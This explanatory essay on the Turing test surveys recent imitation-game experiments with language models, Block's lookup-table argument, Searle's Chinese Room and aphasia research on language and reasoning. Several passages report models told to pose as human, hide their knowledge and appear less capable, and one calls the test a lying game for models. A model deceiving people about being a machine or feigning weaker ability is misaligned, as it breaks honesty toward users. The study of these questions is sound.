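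The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was already old when the paper appeared in its present form in August 2026. The researchers instructed it to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting online. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself because the software around it controls when a message appears. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, so a poor prompt could easily have made GPT-4-Turbo fail. The experiment is good evidence about one model as set up in one laboratory, but it does not support Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that the result may extend to other language models.

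A Finnish experiment without a time limit had the opposite result. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Earlier experiments had also shown that majority Finns are hard to imitate, even for people of Somali descent who grew up in Finland.

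In each of the 36 games, the judge wrote a question, saw an answer from a person and one from the model, and chose between them. The judge repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, because the judges did no better than chance.

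With so few games, though, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but every participant had to answer someone else's questions while judging a pair of witnesses. The judges asked only about five questions each, fewer than in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The software also helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer, so that it could write one of similar length.

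The judges' explanations are more informative than the score. In one game, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One said, in very casual Finnish, not to stress so much about what others think. The other advised starting exercise earlier and investing in Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because its answer was missing a comma and used a colloquial word form. Of the 23 decisions in which judges explicitly relied on colloquial language, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen note that language is usually the best clue when one group of people imitates another, because outsiders make mistakes in the local way of speaking. It was the worst clue here because the judges did not expect a machine to have mastered casual Finnish.

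The model also wrote its own persona. When Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a suitable prompt, it replied with instructions to be brief, hesitate, forget details and sometimes be inconsistent. The stated aim was to appear credible as an ordinary person rather than intelligent or helpful. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently work out how to appear humanlike when asked. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

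Such success may not carry over to every subject. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. However, a climber who asks about fear is testing for a kind of experience, and a person who had never climbed might do no better than the model.

### Recorded and live conversations

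How much the judge can do also matters. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, three in language and three in vision. They then asked 1,916 human judges to say which answers came from people, in more than 72,000 tests. A 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans*, describes the conversation tests in detail.

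In one version, judges only read recorded conversations. They correctly recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, for an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. They classed conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time, but classed Blenderbot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT, as human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine. Blenderbot was also harder to detect than the more capable GPT-3.5.

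In a live version, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges, and the judges identified the machine every time. They could ask awkward questions, and the model sometimes answered personal or unsafe ones by saying that it was an AI program. Differences in the length and timing of its answers may also have helped the judges. When the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 therefore failed partly because of how it had been trained to behave, and truthfully saying that it is a machine doesn't show that it can't think.

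Comparing the two versions suggests that interrogation is much more effective than reading, as Turing's discussion of the viva voce would lead us to expect. The size of the effect is uncertain because the live test used only a few models and the conditions differed in several other ways.

Human judges also miss clues in the answers they read, so whether a machine passes depends partly on who or what is judging. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to sort answers into human and machine, and it did much better than people on image captions and word associations. In conversation, Blenderbot was the easiest system for the classifier to identify but the hardest for people. Chatbots are not necessarily good judges either. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven of them identified just three AI participants in 98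 tests.

### Does the test confuse conversation with intelligence?

Long before a machine could hold a conversation, philosophers complained that Turing had confused imitating a thinker with thinking. In a 1964 paper, *The Imitation Game*, Keith Gunderson imagined a game in which a judge puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to say whether a man or a woman stepped on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot might fool the judge as often as the players do, but nobody would conclude that the box had the abilities of a person. Gunderson argued that producing the same effect as a thinker in one game does not show that a machine thinks.

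The usual answer to Gunderson's toe-stepping comparison is that conversation can cover nearly any subject, while stepping on toes tests almost nothing. Dennett's defence of an unrestricted test relies on that breadth, but breadth only matters if the judges use it. In Jones and Bergen's games they mostly did not, so the comparison is less unfair to the test as people now run it than to the one Turing imagined.

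Robert French made a different complaint in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He described islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who decide that something can fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes and bats would fail their test. He argued that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence. A judge could identify a machine by asking questions that depend on the unconscious associations people acquire by living a human life, such as whether an invented word would be a good name for a breakfast cereal. The judge could then compare the machine's answers with those from earlier surveys of people.

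One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks comes close to French's idea. People and machines gave a one-word association to each cue word, and human judges could barely tell the two apart, recognising 58% of the human answers and 47% of the machine ones. The classifier did much better. So French seems to have been right that associations carry traces of a human life, or at least of a human source. But he did not foresee how well a program could reproduce them by learning from text, or how little an unaided judge would notice. Neither result is much evidence of whether the machine can reason, which is the point of the seagull story.

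Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the test was harmful as a goal for research. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* quotes their objection that a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble", and that computing should instead produce systems that amplify human abilities. Their description fits the recent winners well. GPT-4.5 did best when told to hide what it knew, so its score partly measured how well it could appear less capable than it was.

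Melanie Mitchell, in *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence* (2024), compares conversation with chess. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and they changed their minds after computers did so without it. Fluent conversation may also turn out not to require general intelligence. The comparison is a reason for caution about inferring intelligence from fluent conversation, but it doesn't show that language models lack intelligence, since conversation draws on many more abilities than chess.

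Jones and Bergen, who ran the experiments, now accept much of this criticism. They propose that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and differs from the judge's idea of a machine. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than humans. It would also mean that the results go out of date quickly as people learn what chatbots are like.

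The results in their own table support their view. GPT-4o and ELIZA won almost equally often, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain a proof while ELIZA rearranges sentences. A measure of thinking should not rate the two as equals, whatever one believes about how well GPT-4o thinks. GPT-4.5 also scored very differently depending on its persona. In image captioning, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the systems that scored best on standard measures of accuracy were not reliably the best at passing for human.

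Seeming human is still partly related to thinking. To win a 15-minute game, a model has to give relevant answers to about eleven unpredictable messages without contradicting itself, which takes some of what Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence. ELIZA cannot do this, and it lost 83% of those games. Passing therefore shows more than good grammar, but it gives little indication of how well the model would handle a hard problem, because the judges rarely set one.

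### Harder versions of the test

Defenders of Turing's idea can reply that short tests with ordinary judges are weak versions of his test, so it would not be surprising if they measured little. Jones and Bergen agree that games lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass. They also suggest using experts in AI or psychology as judges, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback.

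In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a much stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges had only those five minutes to question both witnesses.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise or training helps judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Feedback during a short training session made no significant difference. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. But self-reported familiarity is a poor measure of expertise, and none of these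 results shows how a determined specialist would do in two hours.

A stricter test would not necessarily be a better test of thinking. If an expert asks both witnesses for a proof in advanced algebra and only one supplies it, the expert will correctly conclude that this witness is the machine. Zhang and colleagues mention that technical jargon in physics and chemistry could also give the machine away, because it is difficult for most people but not for the models. A judge who wants to know whether the machine can reason has to look for problems that it gets wrong, and the human witness then provides little more than a standard of comparison.

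Whether machines have passed depends on the version of the test. Some have done better than Turing's forecast for five minutes of questioning, and some have reached 50% in 15-minute games with lay judges. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* counts machines as having passed the test as first conceived, but treats it as only one of many pieces of evidence about intelligence. There is no comparable result for hours of questioning by experts. The only experiment to include Turing's own comparison with men imitating women used GPT-4-Turbo, so that comparison needs repeating with newer models.

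### Proposals to replace it

At a meeting in London in October 2025 to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, speakers from several fields called for retiring the test, mainly because people are too easy to fool, according to Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. Kay suggested that scientific papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's should have a fairly short one.

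The experiments support only part of this complaint. People who are trying to spot a machine identify ELIZA as one about four times in five, so the gullibility of Weizenbaum's users is a poor guide to how judges behave in a test. The judges' reliance on typos and slang is a better reason to distrust their verdicts. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, offered another argument, that language models make the test irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". As Lin points out, that describes only the mechanism. Her narrower claim, that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations, is easier to defend.

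Temtsin and colleagues expect the test to remain central for years and want to keep it, partly because it can show how well a system deceives people. Most objections to the test don't rule out this use, because a test that rewards pretending to be human is well suited to measuring how well a system pretends. In UC San Diego's account, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it.

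CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an August 2026 *Science* article by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues, who argue that the old focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They propose evaluating AI from three other standpoints. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than where it ranks on a single scale that runs up to human level and beyond. Partnership concerns whether working with the system improves people's own thinking or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns the wider and longer-term effects on society.

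The last two could matter a great deal for policy, but a calculator could do well on both, and no one would suppose that it thinks. Diversity comes closest to Turing's original concern. It would score abilities separately instead of giving a single verdict, so a machine could score very differently on conversation and mathematical reasoning.

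## Could something converse perfectly without thinking?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that better judges would not fix Turing's test, though its defenders can blame the judges for how little it has measured so far. He described a machine that could give a sensible reply to anything anyone typed but that, in his view, had no intelligence at all.

Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. Before attacking the test, he made it as strong as he could. He removed the judge, who might be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against machines. He instead defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition covers questions a judge could have asked but didn't, so a machine cannot satisfy it by luck. It also counts an intelligent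 person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid as intelligent, because they still have the capacity. And it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

### Block's lookup machine

Block's argument against this definition runs as follows.

1. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of different conversations could take place in an hour.
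2. In some of these conversations, everything the second party types is sensible. A large enough team with enough time could list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints its fourth line, and so on for the hour.
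4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, and it satisfies the definition.
5. But all it does is match and copy. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits whatever intelligence its replies display to the people who wrote them.
6. The capacity to converse sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

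Shieber traces the basic idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary idea of it.

Block's conclusion rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour but does not require any other way in particular. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. Refusing to call them intelligent for that reason would be chauvinism.

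The argument depends on step 5, which Block supports with comparisons. A two-way radio gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions and thinks of answers. With the lookup machine, people did the thinking before the conversation began. In another comparison, a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. His brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Shieber gives a six-line program that uses the same trick to pass two Turing tests at once, by sending each judge's messages to the other.

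Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it copies its authors. In a footnote, he says that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no authors to copy. He thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits that he cannot say much more than that. But his argument doesn't need a fuller account of intelligence. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could likewise reject it without having a better definition.

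Block does not think this complaint applies to every computer, even though programmers are responsible for whatever a computer can do. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that very conversation.

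### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation lasts 100 words, about half a minute of speech, and there are ten sensible choices for each word. That makes 10^100 different conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on each atom would need a hundred billion billion universes to hold them all. Ten choices is a rough guess, but even with two choices for each word, the number of conversations passes 10^80 after 266 words.

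Block mentions a smaller design, in which the machine stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the machine's own words don't multiply the number of branches. If each side contributes 50 of the 100 words, the tree has 10^50 branches, which is about the number of atoms in the Earth. In a conversation twice as long, the number is 10^100 again.

Even these figures are too low, because a judge can type things that are not sensible. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful count. He limited the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of the 10,000 commonest words, and estimated that this still allowed about 10^367 different messages at each turn. For an hour with 50 turns he puts the tree at about 10^17,500 positions. (His own figures multiply to more than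 10^18,000, but the universe is far too small for either.)

Block himself estimated that the table for an hour of conversation would hold 10^1500 conversations. The size did not worry him because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only had to be logically possible, even if no one could build it.

The calculation does matter to anyone who treats conversation as evidence of thinking. No judge will ever meet Block's machine, so judges have no reason to distrust a good conversation just because such a machine is possible. Proudfoot notes that Turing's remarks in his 1952 broadcast suggest a similar reply, based on the practical limits of storage.

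Block tried to make his machine physically possible. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the whole table could fit inside something the size of a human head. Shieber answered that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

Block also suggested a smaller machine with a limited vocabulary, some stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's. It might imitate someone who talks a lot and doesn't listen. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could shrink the table enough. To shrink it that much, programmers would have to deal with grammar, meaning and how people move between topics, and the result would no longer be the trivial machine that Block's argument depends on.

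### What a long conversation rules out

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and so that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing can still show that a machine is not looking up its replies.

The first part uses the conversations a judge has tried to draw conclusions about those the judge has not. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three quarters of many darts hit red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Now suppose a machine converses sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* randomly chosen tests. If it could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of it doing this well would be below e^(−*k*/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 tests and about one in 10^27 for 1,000.

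A machine that relied on memory would need an enormous table to handle even half of all possible conversations. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store 10^200 bits. English carries only about one bit of information per character, because readers can usually guess much of what comes next, so the number of possible texts roughly doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, the number of possible texts exceeds the storage capacity of the universe. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute at an ordinary rate. If the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, the judge would still need only about 800 words to exceed its capacity. A machine that still gives sensible answers to unpredictable questions after that must be compressing, or working out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. Shieber later returned to the subject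 in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (2014).

This rules out a lookup table as the explanation for a good performance, but a machine could be compact and still not think. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. Block himself suggested another machine that might converse without thinking, a computer that simulates all of a person's neurons and types whatever that person would have typed. It needs no table of conversations, and Block called it "arguably" unintelligent. That claim is much harder to believe than his verdict on the lookup machine, and Shieber reports that Block has since said it went too far.

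Shieber's statistics also assume that the tests are a random sample of all possible conversations. Judges who mostly make small talk are not taking such a sample, so a machine with good stored answers to the most common questions could do well against them without being able to handle much else. The evidence is also weaker for someone who only reads a transcript than for the person who chose the questions, because the machine's makers may have prepared for those questions. Shieber compares such a test to a rigged demonstration.

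### Could the table itself be intelligent?

McDermott goes further than Shieber and questions step 5, the claim that the table is obviously unintelligent. He supposes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to reason as she does. The program loops through reading a message, working out a reply from what it knows, and updating what it knows.

Compilers can rewrite programs to run faster without changing what they do. A compiler may write out the repeated steps of a loop one after another, or carry out a calculation in advance if the inputs are fixed. McDermott imagines a compiler doing both to the Aunt Bertha program without limit. It works out and stores a reply to every message that the judge might type first, then to every possible second message, and so on to the end of the hour-long conversation. The result is an immense list of instructions of the form "if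 the judge has typed this and then this, print that", which is equivalent to Block's table.

None of these changes affects the program's replies, and McDermott sees no point at which it would lose its intelligence. He argues that if the original program could think, we cannot assume that the table does not. He suspects that people dismiss the table because they picture a clerk looking up answers and then attribute the clerk's ignorance to the whole machine.

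The argument assumes that a program could model a mind. McDermott considers this fair, because people who reject that assumption already believe that no program could be intelligent and don't need Block's table to prove it.

The lack of a clear point at which intelligence disappears is not strong evidence that it remains. If someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain, the heap eventually disappears, even though no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. The compiler's work also counts against McDermott. One of his sample questions asks Aunt Bertha for the sum of 347 and 702. The original program would add the numbers when the judge asked. The compiler adds them while building the table, which then contains only the answer, 1,049. McDermott does not allow thinking beings to write the table, because it would then just transmit their thoughts. Yet his compiler has to carry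 out Aunt Bertha's reasoning for every possible conversation, and the table seems to transmit the results in much the same way.

Block therefore still seems right that the finished table doesn't think. But in both stories, either the programmers or the compiler did some reasoning to produce the replies. Fluent conversation has no thinking behind it only in the version where the table appears by cosmic accident. A sensible conversation with a lookup machine would still be good evidence that something had thought about the replies, though not that the machine had.

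### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle made a broader argument against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether the man ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants.

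Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room where people give him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. By following the rules, he does everything a computer would do if it ran them as a program. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

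Block's argument applies only to one very simple kind of machine and leaves open the possibility that a better program could think, while Searle's applies to every program, however complicated. Block rejected Searle's conclusion and thought that some systems made up of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

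In what is known as the systems reply, some critics argued that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

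That answer is not conclusive. A laptop can imitate an old games console, and the imitation console can run games that the laptop's own operating system cannot. Likewise, a system inside the man's head might have an ability that he lacks when he speaks for himself.

Searle considered a version of this idea in which the man has one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to believe the Chinese one understands anything is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. If they were, he added, we might have to say the stomach understands things too, since it can also be described as processing information.

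Searle is right that the systems reply provides no independent evidence of understanding. But his confidence relies heavily on how absurd it seems that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together. Block reports the philosopher William Lycan's warning that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, it might seem just as absurd that the molecules around you were producing an experience. Block replies that the comparison works less well when one person does all the work, as in Searle's room, because there is no crowd of workers to distract us from the whole system. He still concludes that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone.

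In the **robot reply**, others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle first points out that this implicitly concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles.

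This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it is about the man and the critics were talking about the robot. The idea that contact with the world is the missing ingredient also appears again in later work, such as a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate English by listening to an undersea cable.

Searle also considered the objection, similar to Turing's remark about the "polite convention", that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour. He replied that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he would give up that belief on learning that a formal program produced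 the behaviour.

### What the Chinese Room leaves alone

Searle's argument is about understanding, meaning a grasp of what words and symbols are about. He says that if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer and it prints "4", the computer has no idea that "4" means 4. He does not dispute that the answer is right. He says his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

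Searle therefore takes for granted that the room can solve problems. To match a native speaker, the room has to work out that nobody ate the burned hamburger. If someone passed in the sheep problem, written in Chinese, the rules would have to produce 260, or the room would do worse than a native speaker who can add. Searle is describing something that talks fluently and solves problems without understanding, so his example cannot show that something could talk fluently without being able to solve problems.

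Searle would probably not call what the room does reasoning. He says that people who reflect on an arithmetic problem process information in a sense that computers do not. If reasoning requires that kind of processing, the room solves problems without reasoning. But then the argument would not help someone find out whether a machine can solve a problem that is new to it.

Searle's best-known analogy has a similar limit. He argues that a computer simulation of understanding wouldn't understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm wouldn't leave us drenched. But a simulated adding machine gives real totals, so the analogy works only if understanding is more like rain than addition. Searle thinks it is, because he believes understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on a plant's chemistry. He still accepts that a machine could think, since he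 regards the brain as a machine and allows that other materials might have the same powers. His opponents think understanding is more like addition.

### Which argument applies to a language model?

A language model is much too small to be Block's table. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's arithmetic, a table that size could cover every conversation up to about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. The model replies to much longer messages that nobody has written before, so it must be working out at least some of its answers.

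A language model could still resemble a lookup table for some answers. If its training text contains "How was your day?" thousands of times, it can reply from memory, and it may do the same with a familiar sum. Block's distinction between a machine's own intelligence and its programmers' can therefore apply to each answer separately. The wit in a joke repeated from the training text belongs to whoever wrote it, but when a model uses a general method to solve a new problem, the solution is its own. To find out whether a model is repeating an answer or working it out, researchers have to set problems it could not have memorised or examine the network itself.

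A language model is not much like Searle's rule book, because training set its weights and nobody wrote it a rule about burned hamburgers. But Searle's argument does not depend on who wrote the rules or how. A person with a pencil could in principle do all the multiplications that produce a model's reply. At one multiplication per second, a single token from Llama would take about 13,000 years, but the argument doesn't require speed. Some of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested could also describe pictures, which is a small step towards the robot reply. Searle would say that the pictures reach the network only as more numbers.

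If Searle is right, no language model understands anything merely by running its program, however well it solves problems. This is as true of the intact version of OLMo-2, which gave the right number of sheep, as of the altered version, which did not. To find out what reasoning either version did, we have to ask Block's question about how it produced its answer.

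## Do language and reasoning come apart in people?

Block's table and Searle's room are thought experiments, but strokes, infections and genetic conditions can impair language or reasoning in real people. Researchers call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is intact. A double dissociation is when some people lose language but keep reasoning, while others lose reasoning but keep language. The simplest explanation for this pattern is that the two abilities depend on at least partly different parts of the brain.

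Someone who reasons well but cannot speak shows that thought does not need words. This matters to the person, whom strangers may take for stupid, but it is not direct evidence about people who speak fluently. To show that fluent speech can occur without reasoning, we need an example of someone who speaks fluently but cannot reason.

Reasoning without language is still indirectly relevant. If reasoning does not depend on the brain's language areas, an injury could in principle destroy it and leave fluent speech intact. But even a perfect case of this would not show that anyone could become fluent without thinking, because an adult who loses the ability to reason learned to talk while still having it.

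### Arithmetic and logic without grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men, known as S.A., S.O. and P.R., could not form a new sentence or use grammar to understand one. When they heard "The man killed the lion", they could not tell whether it matched a picture of a man killing a lion or of a lion killing a man.

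Varley and colleagues chose arithmetic problems that make similar demands. The problems 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers, just as the two sentences about the lion contain the same words, but their different order changes the answer. To solve 36 ÷ (3 × 2), a person has to treat the part in brackets as a unit, much as a reader has to treat "who killed the lion" as a unit in "The man who killed the lion was angry". Ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6.

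| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (chance is 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Naming pictures aloud | 0/60 | 0/60 | 1/60 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (chance is 16.5) | 60/66 | 61/66 | 60/66 |
| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
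| Problems with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

The men made a fair number of mistakes, but rarely the one expected from a loss of grammar. Only seven of their 52 wrong answers to the bracket problems came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When asked for ever larger numbers below a fixed limit, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997, 2.999 and 2.9999.

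They were probably not doing the sums silently in words. S.A. and S.O. understood and wrote digits perfectly but often got number words wrong. S.O. wrote the correct word for a number of counters 14% of the time. Varley and colleagues conclude that an adult can calculate without using language, though they allow that number words and grammar may help a child learn mathematics.

Arithmetic is only one kind of reasoning, and much of it is routine. In July 2026, Kean, Fung and colleagues reported on tasks that require people to discover a rule, in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*. S.A., now 78, took part again, along with a 50-year-old man known as G.S. Both had severe aphasia and could not reliably work out who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

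The first task tested induction, which means inferring a general rule from examples. A participant might see that 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 1 and that 8, 6 becomes 6, 8, then have to work out that the rule is to reverse the list and apply it to 5, 9, 2. Other rules were to remove repeated numbers, add 2 to every number, or move part of the list to the other end. Testing on a rule stopped once the participant had answered four problems in a row correctly. S.A. discovered 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the two men could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found.

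In the second task, participants chose the shape that completed a pattern. S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. That means S.A. did better than about 99 in 100 people his age, and G.S. better than about 96 in 100.

The evidence from patients is stronger for induction than for deduction (working out what follows from given statements). Kean and colleagues used deduction problems written in sentences, so they did not give the patients a pure test of deduction. The pattern task requires some deduction to rule out wrong answers, but it also requires induction.

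*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such studies. People with severe aphasia have solved logical and causal problems, worked out what someone else believes, found their way around and planned ahead. The paper also describes infants and animals that solve problems without language, and deaf children whose parents did not know a sign language. Some of these children go years with almost no language. This harms them, and some kinds of reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect.

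There are more studies than well-documented patients. S.A., who took part in research for more than three decades, appears in both studies described above and in a third described below. Kean and colleagues defend the use of so few people on the grounds that such severe aphasia is rare and that a patient with a milder form might be reasoning with whatever language remained. One clear case is enough to show that reasoning *can* survive the loss of grammar, but a few selected patients cannot establish how often it does.

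### What brain scans add

Brain imaging lets researchers study the same question in people without brain damage. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 healthy adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They first located each person's language network, the areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. To do this, they found where activity rose more for sentences than for lists of invented words. They then measured activity in those areas during reasoning.

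Each reasoning task had an easier version for comparison. In the induction task, participants either had to discover a rule or apply one the researchers gave them. In the deduction task, they judged easier and harder arguments. One easy argument begins with the rule that a block isn't yellow if it is large, adds that the block is large, and concludes that it isn't yellow. A harder one begins with the same rule but adds that the block is yellow, and concludes that it isn't large. Both are valid, but the second requires the reader to work backwards. If reasoning used the language network, the harder version of each task should have produced more activity there.

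| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against invented words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Discovering a rule against applying one | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard against easy arguments | −0.04 | No |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | No |

The one significant effect of reasoning was about a sixth as large as the effect of sentences. Discovering rules and completing patterns instead raised activity in the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. The harder arguments did not raise activity in this network, but they did activate other frontal and parietal areas. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on several systems.

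Subtracting the language network's response to easy arguments from its response to hard ones would miss any reasoning that uses language equally for both. The network responded strongly to both kinds of argument, about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues reasonably attribute this to reading, but part of the response could also come from using language to reason. The null result shows that the network does not respond more strongly when the logic gets harder, which leaves open whether it contributes to reasoning at all.

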